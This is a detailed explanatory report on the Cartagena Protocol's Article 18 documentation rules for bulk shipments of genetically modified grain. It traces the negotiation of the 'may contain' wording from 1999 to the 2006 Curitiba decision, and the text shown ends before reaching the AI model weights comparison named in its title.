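# Documentation of shipments that “may contain” modified organisms, and what the rules suggest for copied AI model weights

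## Modified organisms, bulk grain and what Article 18 covers

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on moving genetically modified organisms between countries. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000, under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and it came into force on 11 September 2003. Article 18 covers how these organisms are transported and what documents must accompany them. Documents for modified seed meant for planting must identify the organism. For bulk grain, the negotiators settled on a weaker requirement, a statement that the cargo “may contain” modified organisms. Governments have argued since about whether exporters should have to state exactly what is aboard.

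The Protocol binds only those that have joined it, called Parties. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) lists 173 Parties as of 6 July 2026, including the European Union. Their governing body, the Meeting of the Parties, last met at a conference in Yerevan in October 2026. The conference's results include a decision on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

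The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, which are among the largest grain exporters, are not Parties to the Cartagena Protocol, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. DTN's *Cash Market Moves* (2025) reported an industry estimate that the United States alone would account for 38.4 percent of world maize exports in the 2025/26 season.

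### Why a kernel counts and a bottle of oil does not

The Protocol uses the term living modified organism, or LMO, which Article 3 defines as a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material that comes from modern biotechnology (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000). "Living" means able to replicate or transfer genetic material, and includes sterile plants and viruses. "Modern biotechnology" covers laboratory work on DNA and RNA and the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, but not ordinary crossing and selection. *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, by Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, notes that the new combination need not change anything visible. People therefore cannot rely on sight to recognise a modified kernel.

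A modified maize kernel is a seed, so it can germinate in soil and pass on its modified DNA, whatever its intended use. Flour and oil cannot do this. Mackenzie and colleagues therefore place refined oil from modified soya outside the commodity rules, but include soybeans shipped to an oil mill. The Oakland Institute's *Introduction to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* makes the same distinction for food aid, counting whole maize and whole soybeans but not a processed corn-soy blend. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Cartagena Protocol* also lists starch for cardboard and ethanol for fuel as non-living products.

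"Modified maize" is too broad a name for most regulatory purposes. Regulators and laboratories identify modified plants by transformation event, which is one particular insertion of new DNA into a plant's genome. Breeders cross the plant that carries it into many commercial varieties, and every descendant that inherits the insertion carries the same event. *Documentation Requirements Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Garton, Falkner and Tarasofsky, 2006) explains that each event has a code that distinguishes it from other modified lines. MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, is one event. A single cargo of maize can contain kernels with many different events.

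### Grain for eating that people sometimes plant

The Protocol's purpose is mainly environmental. Its aim under Article 1 is the safe transfer, handling and use of LMOs that may harm biological diversity, also taking into account risks to human health and focusing on movements across borders. Seed is the obvious concern for such a treaty, and the negotiations began with it, according to Garton and colleagues. But most of the LMOs in trade are commodities such as soybeans, maize, rapeseed and cotton. The Protocol has a separate category for these, called LMOs for direct use as food or feed, or for processing (LMO-FFPs).

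According to Mackenzie and colleagues, some governments argued that an environmental treaty should not cover grain shipped for food, feed or processing. They said that people and animals would eat the grain or factories would process it, so it posed no threat to biodiversity in the importing country. Other governments answered that grain spills during shipment and processing, and that some people plant it on purpose. Garton and colleagues add that in many developing countries, people use imported food grain as seed in times of crisis. For example, a household that has lost its own seed can plant some of the whole maize it receives.

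The importers' argument holds even if people plant very little of the grain. One field of modified maize can pollinate neighbouring fields, and farmers who save seed may carry the modification into the next season. Milling the grain at the port would prevent planting, though not spillage before milling. The Protocol would also not cover the milled product, because maize meal is not alive.

The result was two import procedures. Seed and other LMOs for release into the environment need the importing country's prior consent. The exporting side notifies that country before the first shipment, and the country has 270 days to decide. Failure to reply does not count as consent. Commodities follow a lighter procedure. A country that approves a crop for its own market tells the others within 15 days, and each importing country then decides under its own law.

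Those notices go to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's public online register. Governments also post their biosafety laws, import decisions and risk assessment summaries there. Mackenzie and colleagues stress that the commodity procedure leaves the importing country to check the register for new crops, whereas for seed the exporting side has to notify it. A country without access to the register can ask for paper copies. An official can look up which maize events a country has reported as approved, but the register doesn't record what each ship carries. To find that out, the official needs the cargo's papers or a laboratory test.

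### How a maize cargo loses its identity

Suppose an American farmer grows modified maize, a neighbour grows unmodified maize, and both truck their harvest to the same local elevator, a store with machinery for lifting and loading grain. If the two loads are of similar quality, the operator has no reason to keep them apart and puts them in the same bin. The maize may then move to a river elevator, which loads barges. Inland and river elevators get more than half of their maize from other elevators, according to the U.S. Grains Council's *Corn Export Cargo Quality Report 2016/2017*, so much of it has already been mixed at least once when it arrives.

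Most American export grain then travels by barge to a port. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Export Elevator Overview*, workers at the port elevator unload the barges and store the grain in bins by type and grade. To fill an order, they open the gates under several bins by precise amounts so that the blend meets the grade in the contract. A mechanical sampler sweeps through the moving grain every 12 to 25 seconds, and inspectors grade the cargo in portions. If a portion fails, the elevator usually cleans it, mixes it with better grain and submits it again. An elevator can load 60,000 tons in under two days. Several customers often share the lot at the destination.

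The elevator blends grain deliberately to deliver a uniform product, since no customer wants a pocket of bad grain. Grade depends on things like damaged kernels and foreign matter, not on which transformation event the grain carries. The information about who grew what disappears early because nobody in the ordinary bulk trade pays to keep it.

The quantities make it hard to recover later. According to slides on the site of the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty on plant health, one 50,000-ton ship holds as much as 38 barges or 2,200 trucks. One truckload is therefore about 0.05 percent of the cargo, and twenty truckloads of one event, spread evenly through the ship, make up just under 1 percent. The slides also describe total separation of varieties in this system as impossible. That conclusion is convenient for exporters, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong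 for ordinary bulk shipments.

Some grain is identity-preserved, which means it is kept separate from farm to buyer, with a record made at each handover. Typically the buyer agrees terms with the farmer before planting. The farmer sows seed of known origin at a distance from other maize and cleans the harvester and truck. The grain then goes into a bin set aside at the elevator or into containers. The exporter can state which events the cargo contains, or that it should contain none, but gives up the freedom to blend it with other grain. Buyers usually ask for identity preservation when the crop has a special quality they will pay for.

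Even this chain does not guarantee purity. Maize pollen drifts between open fields, and kernels lodge in machinery. The trade uses the term "adventitious presence" for modified material that gets into a lot unintentionally and is technically unavoidable. Any rule on shipping documents therefore has to set a threshold for how much of this material a lot may contain before the documents must mention it.

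### What Article 18 requires

Article 18 has three paragraphs. Under the first, Parties must require safe handling, packaging and transport for all LMOs, including grain, that are intentionally moved across borders within the Protocol's scope, and must take existing international rules into account. Mackenzie and colleagues cite the United Nations recommendations on dangerous goods, which cover certain modified micro-organisms, as an example of these existing rules.

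Paragraph 2 sets documentation requirements for LMOs according to their intended use. Paragraph 2(a) covers LMOs for food, feed or processing. Paragraph 2(b) covers those for contained use, which means work inside a laboratory or other facility under measures that effectively limit contact with the environment. Paragraph 2(c) covers those for release into the environment, chiefly planting, and any other LMOs within the Protocol's scope. The three categories compare as follows in the Centre for International Law's text of the treaty.

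| | 2(a) Food, feed, processing | 2(b) Contained use | 2(c) Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about the cargo | “May contain” LMOs; not for intentional introduction into the environment | Contents are LMOs | Contents are LMOs |
| Which LMO it is | Left to a later decision | Not required | Identity and relevant traits |
| Safe handling, storage, transport and use | Not required | Any requirements | Any requirements |
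| Contacts | Contact point for further information | Contact point, with name and address of the recipient | Contact point and, as appropriate, importer and exporter |
| Declaration that the shipment conforms to the Protocol | Not required | Not required | Required |

A modified maize kernel could travel under any of the three, depending on whether it is going to a feed mill, a research greenhouse or a farmer's field, though its ability to grow is the same in each case. The category with by far the largest volumes has the least detailed documentation, which reflects what a bulk exporter knows more than what an importer might want to know. The negotiators intended the gap in the first column to be temporary, and told the Parties to decide on details, including the identity of the LMOs, within two years of the Protocol's entry into force.

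The information can go in existing shipping documents, for example as a few lines on the commercial invoice, instead of on a separate form. In 2002 a preparatory committee urged governments to do this with the details for 2(b) and 2(c) while they considered a separate template. Its recommendation appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. A separate paper that carries only the LMO information is called a stand-alone document. Article 18 does not specify what language the papers should be in, and Mackenzie and colleagues thought the Parties should look at this omission.

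The third paragraph requires the Meeting of the Parties to consider whether new standards for identification, handling, packaging and transport are needed. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, Transport, Packaging and Identification* dates the start of that work to the third meeting, in 2006, and the Parties did not ask for an online conference to identify gaps in existing standards until 2008.

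All these duties fall on governments, which must impose them on shippers through national law. In Article 18, a “transboundary movement” means a movement from one Party to another, so the article does not directly apply to a cargo from New Orleans, because the United States is not a Party. Article 24 covers trade with non-Parties and requires only that it be consistent with the Protocol's objective. An importing Party may still require documentation for an American cargo under its own law.

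### Shipping papers, consumer labels and traceability

People often confuse these three and use arguments about one against another. Customs officers, biosafety officials and the firms that handle the cargo read the shipping papers that accompany a shipment across a border. A consumer label is on the packet in the shop. The Protocol has no rule about consumer labels, which Mackenzie and colleagues describe as a matter for the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food-standards body of two United Nations agencies. A country can require a label on oil from modified soybeans even if the oil crossed the border without Article 18 papers. Modified maize that had those papers may go to a pig farm instead of a shop, so shoppers won't see a label on it.

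Traceability is the ability to follow a product back to the farm or seed it came from, through the records of everyone who handled it. An invoice covers only one journey, so traceability requires records from every stage that can be matched to each other. A bulk cargo can have entirely correct papers under 2(a) even if nobody can trace it further back than the bins at the port.

Article 18 does not require traceability or identity preservation, but Mackenzie and colleagues report that some governments feared clear identification in the shipping documents would indirectly lead to costly segregation. The fear was reasonable, because an exporter who has to name the events in a cargo must either test the grain or have tracked it since the farm, and grain in the bulk supply chain is not ordinarily tracked.

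## Cartagena and Montreal, 1999–2000: how the words “may contain” were agreed

Disagreement over bulk grain blocked the Protocol in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 and nearly blocked it again in Montreal in January 2000. By the last night in Montreal, governments were arguing over what a grain exporter should have to write on shipping papers. Negotiators agreed on “may contain” in private, shortly before governments adopted the treaty. The surviving accounts differ on parts of what happened.

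### The failure at Cartagena

A working group under Veit Koester of Denmark had been preparing the text since July 1996. When it met for the last time, in Cartagena on 14 February 1999, its draft still had about 500 brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed. Koester gives that figure in the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a 2003 collection of essays by people involved with the treaty. He tried to break the deadlock with his own text, which had no brackets.

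That text left agricultural commodities out of the prior-consent procedure for seed, and the final days of negotiations centred on this omission, according to Third World Network's *10 Articles on the Biosafety Protocol* (2000). Third World Network is a campaigning organisation in Malaysia that helped African governments with their draft, so its account is partisan, but it is also one of the few written by people close to the importers' side.

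Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, took over the talks for the last two days. The European Union offered a package, which the Convention on Biological Diversity printed with the meeting's decision. The package left the first meeting of the Parties to decide how the consent rules applied to commodities, and it included a new draft of the article on handling and identification, which became Article 18. The main exporting countries, known as the Miami Group, rejected the offer. Richard Ballhorn of Canada's foreign ministry confirms in the Secretariat's collection that Canada blocked consensus for the group because other negotiators would not respond to exporters' major concerns. Governments suspended the meeting.

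Writers disagree about why the talks failed. Garton and colleagues say importers insisted that shipping papers state that a cargo contains LMOs and name the type, and exporters refused because of the cost. Third World Network points to the consent procedure. Consent was probably the larger obstacle, since the first item in the European package dealt with it. But a grain exporter would have seen the two demands as one problem, because a country cannot give or refuse consent to a particular crop without knowing which crop is coming.

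### The five groups

Governments had by then formed five negotiating groups. The Miami Group consisted of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. According to Third World Network, commodities made up more than 90 percent of the group's LMO exports. The group wanted the bulk trade to continue without segregation and would accept an exchange of information about approved crops. The United States was a leading member, although it could not join the Protocol without first ratifying the Convention on Biological Diversity.

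Most developing countries, more than a hundred of them, formed the Like-Minded Group. Its chief spokesperson was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, an Ethiopian biologist. The group wanted a procedure for grain as strict as the one for seed, and shipping papers that identified modified grain as modified.

The other three groups stood between these positions. The European Union already had its own law on segregating and labelling modified products, and it favoured a separate procedure for commodities. The Compromise Group began with Switzerland, Norway, Japan, Mexico and South Korea, and Singapore and New Zealand joined later. The countries of Central and Eastern Europe wanted the consent procedure to cover all LMOs, with a separate paragraph on grain.

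It is harder to establish what these three groups wanted for the shipping papers. The fullest daily record is *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on environmental negotiations. Its reporters respected the confidentiality of the closed talks and wrote “one group” instead of naming the group.

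### Mayr's consultations in Montreal and Vienna

Mayr met the groups' spokespersons in Montreal on 1 July 1999 to check that they still wanted a treaty. In September he brought them to Vienna for five days. He seated two spokespersons for each group at a round table, and they drew coloured balls from a bag to set the speaking order. The format mattered to the importers. Egziabher recalled that in Cartagena the Miami and European negotiators had tried to close a deal between themselves, until he told them it was worthless without his group.

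On commodities, the Compromise Group proposed an alternative consent procedure. According to Third World Network, the discussion made some progress until the Miami Group said it would accept no new obligation that might limit its exports. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives a more favorable account, reporting agreement on a basic set of concepts for commodities. The BRIDGES Weekly Trade News Digest (1999) reported a renewed will to finish but no major breakthrough.

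Pressure on the exporters grew that autumn. European consumers were protesting against modified food. In December the World Trade Organization's conference in Seattle collapsed, which ended some exporters' plan to discuss biotechnology there. Mayr then sent governments a paper suggesting wording on the main disputes.

### What importers and exporters argued

Talks resumed in Montreal on 20 January 2000, with a formal session from 24 to 28 January. François Pythoud of Switzerland chaired a smaller group on commodities. For the article on documentation, the group started from the European package from Cartagena.

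The importers again pointed out that people can plant grain sold as food. As Egziabher put it, “a seed is a seed”. They added that many developing countries cannot enforce the distinction between food and seed once grain is inside the border. They concluded that a government needs to assess, test and monitor imported grain much as it would seed, and that it cannot do so unless someone tells it which organisms a shipment contains. Delegates in Pythoud's group added that shipping documents help to limit the damage after an accident, and that without them a government cannot tell whether anyone has followed the Protocol.

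This argument is weaker for assessment than for monitoring. Annex II of the treaty text in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature* (2000) requires a Party's notice to the Biosafety Clearing-House about a newly approved crop to include any unique identification and a risk assessment. An importing government can therefore study an approved event before any ship arrives. But the Clearing-House does not cover individual cargoes, so without more detailed shipping documents the government's laboratory would have to test for every approved event. The duty to report also binds only Parties, so an importer of American grain depends on what the United States chooses to contribute.

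Exporters began their argument with the fact that the bulk trade mixes grain. By 2003 more than 60 percent of Canadian canola was modified, Ballhorn wrote for the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Some delegates in Montreal said that nobody could know the exact quantity of LMOs in a shipment or its final destination. Others pointed out that governments had not agreed on a threshold for identification. Naming the contents of each lot would also mean paying for segregation or tests. Dennis Stephens of the Canadian Grain Council put the annual trade at about 200 million tonnes of cereals and more than 70 million tonnes of oilseeds, so even a small charge per tonne would add up to a large sum.

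An exporter can write more than “may contain” even when the shipment is mixed. An exporter who does not know which events are in the hold can still list those that farmers in the exporting country grow commercially. That requires no segregation, and the importer would know from the list what to test for.

The two cases are compatible. Finding out what is in mixed grain costs money. Exporters wanted the importing governments that wanted to know to pay, and importers wanted the firms that mixed and sold the grain to pay.

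### The last night in Montreal

On Wednesday 26 January, Pythoud proposed a new draft. The groups agreed that shipping documents should identify LMOs for food, feed or processing, but not on how. One group wanted the documents to give “any unique identification” as well as the identity of the organisms. Another preferred a statement that the cargo was not for intentional introduction into the environment. Both phrases are in the final article, though the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the group behind either. By Thursday the negotiators had almost reached agreement in concept, but the specific identification requirements were still open.

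Mayr planned the closing session for six o'clock on Friday evening, then moved it to nine and then to eleven. According to Third World Network, delegates knew by nine that the groups had settled the role of precaution in import decisions and the Protocol's relation to trade agreements, two questions that most people had expected to be harder than the documents for grain shipments. The groups had not yet agreed on the grain documents. Mayr opened the session at 11.40 and suspended it just before midnight so that translators could work on the text and the groups could keep discussing Article 18.

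Some hours later Egziabher gathered the Like-Minded Group at the front of the hall. He said the Miami Group would accept only a statement that commodity shipments “may contain” LMOs, and that all the other groups, including the European Union, had agreed. Whether there would be a Protocol, he told them, now depended on the Like-Minded Group. The delegate of Antigua and Barbuda called the clause unacceptable but said he would not block it. Nobody else objected.

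Mayr reopened the session at 4.40 in the morning and recommended the draft with one amendment, to the paragraph on documentation for grain shipments. Governments adopted the Protocol ten minutes later. The amendment introduced the “may contain” statement and required the Parties to decide on detailed requirements within two years.

There is good evidence that the Miami Group insisted on the wording. Third World Network reports what Egziabher told his own side after closed talks in which he was a principal. Garton and colleagues also write that negotiators chose “may contain” over “contains” to calm exporters' fears. The exporters' side offers no competing account. Ballhorn's essay does not discuss where the phrase came from, and even lists it among the Canadian grain industry's worries. Mayr's recollections do not mention the clause. When the European Commission asked member states in March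 2000 for authority to sign, it wrote that the Community had reached all its main objectives, but it did not describe the bargaining. It is not known who first wrote down the two words.

It is also unclear what the exporters gave in return. On Egziabher's account, the importers got the Protocol itself. There may have been a wider exchange, since the Miami Group had just accepted an operative clause on precaution after arguing against one, and may have expected something on shipping papers in return. The order of events fits, but no participant describes such a bargain. Within Article 18, the only visible concession to the importers is the two-year deadline, and Third World Network reports only that a further clause “was added”, without saying who asked for it.

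Sources also disagree about whether the exporters went back on a settled point. Third World Network writes that many delegates thought the segregation and identification of commodities had already been agreed, and accuses the Miami Group of holding the world hostage. The Bulletin's day-by-day record only partly supports this. The groups had accepted identification in principle, but had not settled all week what it would consist of. The Miami Group used this unsettled point when refusal would harm everyone else most. Ballhorn saw the group differently, as bringing practical experience to negotiators who mostly did not know the grain trade.

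### Article 18.2(a), clause by clause

Under the first of the paragraph's two sentences, each Party must require the papers accompanying LMOs for food, feed or processing to clearly identify “that they ‘may contain’ living modified organisms”. “They” can refer only to the LMOs, so on a literal reading the organisms may contain organisms, even though a modified kernel is itself an LMO and does not contain one.

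The negotiators must have meant that the shipment may contain modified organisms. Haste probably explains the slip. The paragraphs on laboratory material and seed require papers that identify “them as living modified organisms”, which makes sense, and the late amendment seems to have put a new ending on a similar sentence without changing its subject. The grain trade's coalition later corrected the grammar by recommending a sentence for invoices that begins “This shipment may contain”, which Stephens quotes in the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's collection.

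The slip leaves open how exporters would decide when to make the statement. If the duty applies only to cargoes that actually contain LMOs, they have to know whether a cargo contains any before they can decide. To avoid this, Stephens's coalition proposed that exporters make the statement whenever the exporting country had authorised or sold an LMO of the same species. They could omit it if buyer and seller had agreed on a “non-LMO” shipment with at least 95 percent unmodified content and the importing country's rules allowed this. A 50,000-ton ship could then carry up to 2,500 tons of modified grain, about 110 truckloads, without any statement. An official would learn little from the words “may contain” beyond what they could already infer from the crop and its country of origin.

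The phrase “may contain” commits the exporter to very little, because almost no test result can contradict it. If an importing country tests a cargo of maize for modified events, including MON 810, the phrase can be accurate whether or not the test finds any.

| Statement in the papers | Test finds no modified maize | Test finds only MON 810 | Test finds MON 810 and another event |
|---|---|---|---|
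| “May contain” LMOs | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Contains LMOs | In doubt | Consistent | Consistent |
| Contains MON 810 and no other event | In doubt | Consistent | Contradicted |

The entries read "in doubt" where the sample might have missed modified kernels elsewhere in the ship. An exporter can fail to comply by leaving the statement off a cargo that needs it, but the statement itself can hardly be wrong. Garton and colleagues note that the wording limits the scope for non-compliance proceedings over grain. Exporters are therefore safest putting the statement on every cargo that could conceivably need it. But Ballhorn reported that Canadian firms feared having to document unmodified crops as well, because handlers mix them with modified ones.

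The papers must also show that the organisms “are not intended for intentional introduction into the environment”. This wording matches the division in Article 7 between the two import procedures, so an official can use it to determine which one applies to the cargo. It does not forbid anyone to plant the grain. It describes the purpose at the time of shipment, so the exporter's statement was still true when made even if a household later plants the grain.

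The paragraph also requires “a contact point for further information” but does not specify who this should be, what the contact has to know or whether the contact has to answer. The grain trade suggested the last exporter before the border and the first importer after it as contacts. Either might answer an enquiry in good faith but be able to give only the name of the port elevator.

The second sentence requires the Meeting of the Parties to “take a decision on the detailed requirements for this purpose”, including the organisms' identity and any unique identification. The two-year deadline for that decision was 11 September 2005.

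The words “for this purpose” can be read in favor of either side. An exporter can argue that the purpose is to make the statement in the first sentence, so the Parties may add details to “may contain” but not replace it. An importer can answer that specifying the organisms' identity already goes beyond “may”. Garton and colleagues take the importers' view and include a review of the phrase itself among the tasks that the second sentence gave the Parties. The text does not mention such a review, but the Parties could hardly have settled what exporters must specify without discussing the phrase.

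### Whether the importers lost

Third World Network was certain at the time that the clause was a defeat, and described near-tearful faces in the Like-Minded Group. But its writers thought the Miami Group had only delayed segregation and labelling, which consumers would eventually force on exporters. Others praised the treaty as a whole, which does not show whether the clause was a defeat. Margot Wallström, the European environment commissioner, called the result “a historic moment”, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission very pleased about Montreal results* (2000). Egziabher wrote that his group had got more than he had thought it could salvage after Cartagena.

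The importers lost the argument over what exporters had to write from the first day. They had wanted papers that identified modified grain as modified, but the agreed statement fits nearly any cargo.

There is a better case for calling the deadline a gain than the mood in the hall suggested. The second sentence is an order, and it explicitly puts identity and unique identification on the agenda. It also moved the argument to the Meeting of the Parties. In Montreal the Miami Group could prevent the adoption of the treaty, but under Article 29 only Parties take decisions at that meeting, and other countries attend as observers. The United States and any other exporter that stayed out of the treaty would therefore have no vote on the detailed requirements. In 2003 Ballhorn listed the referral of important trade questions to that meeting among the concerns of Canadian producers and exporters.

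The deadline is weak because “may contain” remains in force if the Parties miss it, and they did miss it. A Party content with the phrase could withhold its consent and wait. Delay would have hurt the exporters if the sentence had required them to name the events in a cargo from September 2005 unless the Parties decided otherwise. The importers had won a right to reopen the question in a more favourable forum, but they still had to persuade every exporting country that joined.

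At preparatory talks in Montreal in March 2002, technical experts could not agree how much information the shipping documents should carry, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *ICCP 3 Recommendation III/6*. The question was still unresolved when it went to the first Meeting of the Parties, in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004.

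## Kuala Lumpur to Curitiba, 2004–2006: the decision on detailed documentation

The Parties needed three meetings to decide what exporters should add to the words “may contain”. They adopted an interim rule in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004. Brazil and New Zealand blocked a final rule in Montreal in June 2005, at the last meeting before the treaty's deadline. The Parties agreed in Curitiba, Brazil, in March 2006, six months after the deadline. Under that decision, an exporter of mixed grain can still write “may contain” but has to list the modified lines that might be in the cargo.

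### The interim rule of 2004

At the first Meeting of the Parties (MOP-1), importing countries asked exporters to give the name and code of each LMO in a cargo, preferably in a document separate from the invoice. Garton and colleagues explain that developing countries needed this most, because they had the least capacity to test grain and assess risks themselves. Exporters repeated that identifying each LMO was not feasible for bulk cargoes and said that "may contain" was warning enough. Most large exporters had no vote, but Brazil and Mexico, which were Parties with a growing interest in exporting modified crops, did much to keep "may contain" in the text.

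The outcome was decision BS-I/6 A. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Taking a decision on the detailed identification/documentation requirements of living modified organisms* (2005) contains its text. The decision makes three demands, each weaker than the last. The Parties “requested” each other to ensure that documents for food and feed shipments say the shipment may contain LMOs. They “urged” each other to require names and codes. The code could be that of the transformation event or the unique identifier, a nine-character code from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), such as MON-00810-6 for MON 810 maize. They “encouraged” each other to have exporters write “contains” on shipments known to intentionally contain LMOs. The decision also corrected the grammar of Article 18 by applying “may contain” to the shipment.

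The rule was to last until the Parties decided on detailed requirements, and they set up an expert group to draft that decision. The group met in Montreal for three days in March 2005 under François Pythoud, who had chaired the commodities talks in 2000. The experts could not agree and forwarded the chair's own text instead.

Pythoud's text divided cargoes into two kinds. If an exporter knew that a cargo intentionally contained LMOs, the papers would say “contains” and give their names and codes. If the exporter did not know whether it contained any, or which ones, the papers would say that it “may contain” LMOs of that crop approved in the country of origin, and name the country. An official would then have to look up the approved events in the Biosafety Clearing-House. For mixed grain, this text called for less detail than the interim rule, which at least urged names and codes for every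 cargo.

### Brazil and New Zealand block a decision in Montreal

The second meeting (MOP-2) ran from 30 May to 3 June 2005. Delegates came from 101 Parties and 16 non-Parties, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 May* (2005) records that Kiribati, speaking for Asia and the Pacific, called at the opening for a separate document on LMOs. Pythoud and Nematollah Khansari of Iran then led a contact group, a smaller group that negotiates a single dispute, which met from Tuesday until the early hours of Friday.

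Lim and Lim (2005) give the closest account of those nights in *Developing Nations Condemn NZ stance at Montreal*. Both worked for Third World Network, and their report is partisan, as its title suggests, but the official record confirms the main events. They write that most Parties wanted shipping documents to say “contains” and give full details. The majority then offered to keep “may contain” for some cargoes if the documents listed the LMOs that were or might be aboard. Brazil and New Zealand rejected one draft after another, with occasional support from Peru and Mexico. By the end, there were up to eleven versions of various texts.

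New Zealand objected above all to thresholds. The draft only noted that a country may set its own threshold for the adventitious presence of LMOs it has authorised, but New Zealand wanted this removed. It argued that documentation should depend on what the exporter meant to ship, not on what the shipment turned out to contain. One of the co-chairs said he would keep pushing the delegation “until I get a good explanation”. Lim and Lim suspected a delaying tactic, since New Zealand did not grow or export modified crops commercially and its two main negotiators came from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

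A better explanation is that a country that sells unmodified produce has a lot to lose if stray modified kernels trigger paperwork, because its exporters would have to test cargoes they have no reason to think modified. A threshold may not help them much, because it implies that anything above it triggers the duty, whatever the exporter intended. Australia, an observer, made a similar objection in a statement annexed to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2005). Garton and colleagues report that New Zealand's delegate said in Curitiba that he wanted to avoid rules that would affect shipments of unmodified goods, especially organic ones.

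Brazil's position had more to do with its own crops. It had belonged to the Like-Minded Group in 2000 but had since approved modified soybeans for commercial planting. On the last day it also reopened the paragraph on which types of document could carry the information, which the contact group had already settled. Brazil wanted to remove the separate document and leave the commercial invoice and other papers already in use.

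Switzerland then offered a compromise that included a promise to return to the subject at the next meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights for Friday, 3 June 2005* (2005). Birthe Ivars of Norway, who chaired the working group, sent it to the closing session as her own text. The African countries and the European Union were willing to accept it, although it gave them less than they had hoped. Brazil and New Zealand formally objected, and the president ruled that the meeting could not adopt it.

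Two objections were enough to block a decision because the Parties normally decide by consensus. In 2000 the importers had moved the argument to a meeting where the United States would have no vote. They now found that any exporting country that had joined the Protocol could block agreement, as the Miami Group had done earlier.

Lim and Lim wondered whether the duty to decide would lapse with the deadline in September 2005. The European Community said in its closing statement that the duty remained and that the interim rule would apply in the meantime. The secretariat agreed that November that the duty remained. Australia was content with the outcome and told the meeting that “no decision is better than a bad decision”. Third World Network's *Questions asked in New Zealand Parliament on government's stance at MOP 2* (2005) reported that the New Zealand government had to answer questions at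 home about its stance.

### Why Brazil changed its position

The third meeting (MOP-3) opened in Curitiba on 13 March 2006. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 March 2006* (2006), Ethiopia, speaking for the African countries, warned that another failure would condemn the Protocol to death. Many delegates had come prepared to win over Brazil and New Zealand, but Brazil, now the host, supplied the proposal on which the Parties built their decision. *3rd meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (Aguilar, Alvarenga and colleagues, 2006) reports that President Lula da Silva announced the proposal on Tuesday, 14 March.

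Brazil proposed that shipping documents say “contains” for living modified organisms (LMOs) under identity preservation and “may contain” for other LMOs. By 2010, the documents for all LMO shipments would have to say “contains”. Brazil would accept “contains” only with this transition period, according to Chetaille (2006) in *Un nouveau souffle pour le Protocole de Carthagène sur la biosécurité*, an analysis for the French development organisation GRET.

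The change looks smaller when one sets the successive texts side by side.

| | Interim rule, 2004 | Chair's text, March 2005 | Blocked draft, June 2005 | Curitiba decision, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When papers say “contains” | Encouraged if the exporter knows the cargo intentionally contains LMOs | If the exporter knows the cargo intentionally contains LMOs | If the exporter knows the cargo intentionally contains LMOs | If the exporter knows which LMOs, through means such as identity preservation |
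| Names and codes on “may contain” cargoes | Urged | No, only the country of origin | Yes | Yes |
| Separate document | Possible later | For later consideration | Allowed | Allowed under national rules; wider need for later consideration |
| National thresholds | Views invited | Noted | Noted | Not mentioned |
| Later switch to “contains” for all LMO cargoes | No | No | No | For consideration in 2012 |

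In Curitiba, Brazil accepted names and codes for mixed cargoes, which it had refused nine months earlier, and offered a date for ending “may contain”. In return, negotiators dropped the reference to thresholds and the explicit mention of a separate document among the permitted papers. The condition for “contains” also became easier for a bulk exporter to avoid.

*Constructive ambiguity saves LMO labelling discussions at MOP-3* (Bridges Trade BioRes, 2006) reported several explanations for the shift. The Brazilian government had consulted at length before the meeting and did not want the talks to fail in its own country, and its environment ministry had taken a stronger stance. More cynical observers suspected a commercial plan, since strict rules would favour Brazil's exporters if the country could separate modified from conventional crops before its neighbours did.

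The commercial theory is hard to reconcile with what Brazil stood to lose. Osava (2006) points out in *Biosafety Protocol Alive, but Restricted* that Brazil was the only leading agricultural exporter in the Protocol. Its firms would therefore bear costs that American and Argentine competitors avoided. Brazil might have gained on Paraguay and still lost ground to the United States. Its stake in modified crops was also growing. According to Garton and colleagues, Brazil planted 9.4 million hectares of them in 2005, up from 5 million in 2004, the largest increase of any exporting country.

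The political explanation fits the timing better. Osava reports that Brazil settled its position only on the opening Monday, which suggests that ministries were still arguing as delegates arrived. A country with a long-prepared export strategy would probably have settled its position earlier. The European Commission (2006) also credited the result to the Brazilian government's political commitment to the meeting's success.

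### Mexico, Paraguay and the last day

The resistance now came from Paraguay, Peru and Mexico. Paraguay grew 1.8 million hectares of modified soybeans in 2005 and was fairly new to exporting them. Peru grew no modified crops commercially but was drafting rules to promote biotechnology. Latin American countries argued at first that they lacked the money and technology to identify their cargoes within four years. Antonio Patriota, the head of the Brazilian negotiators, told Osava that promises of technical and financial help had overcome this objection. By Friday Peru was supporting the compromise.

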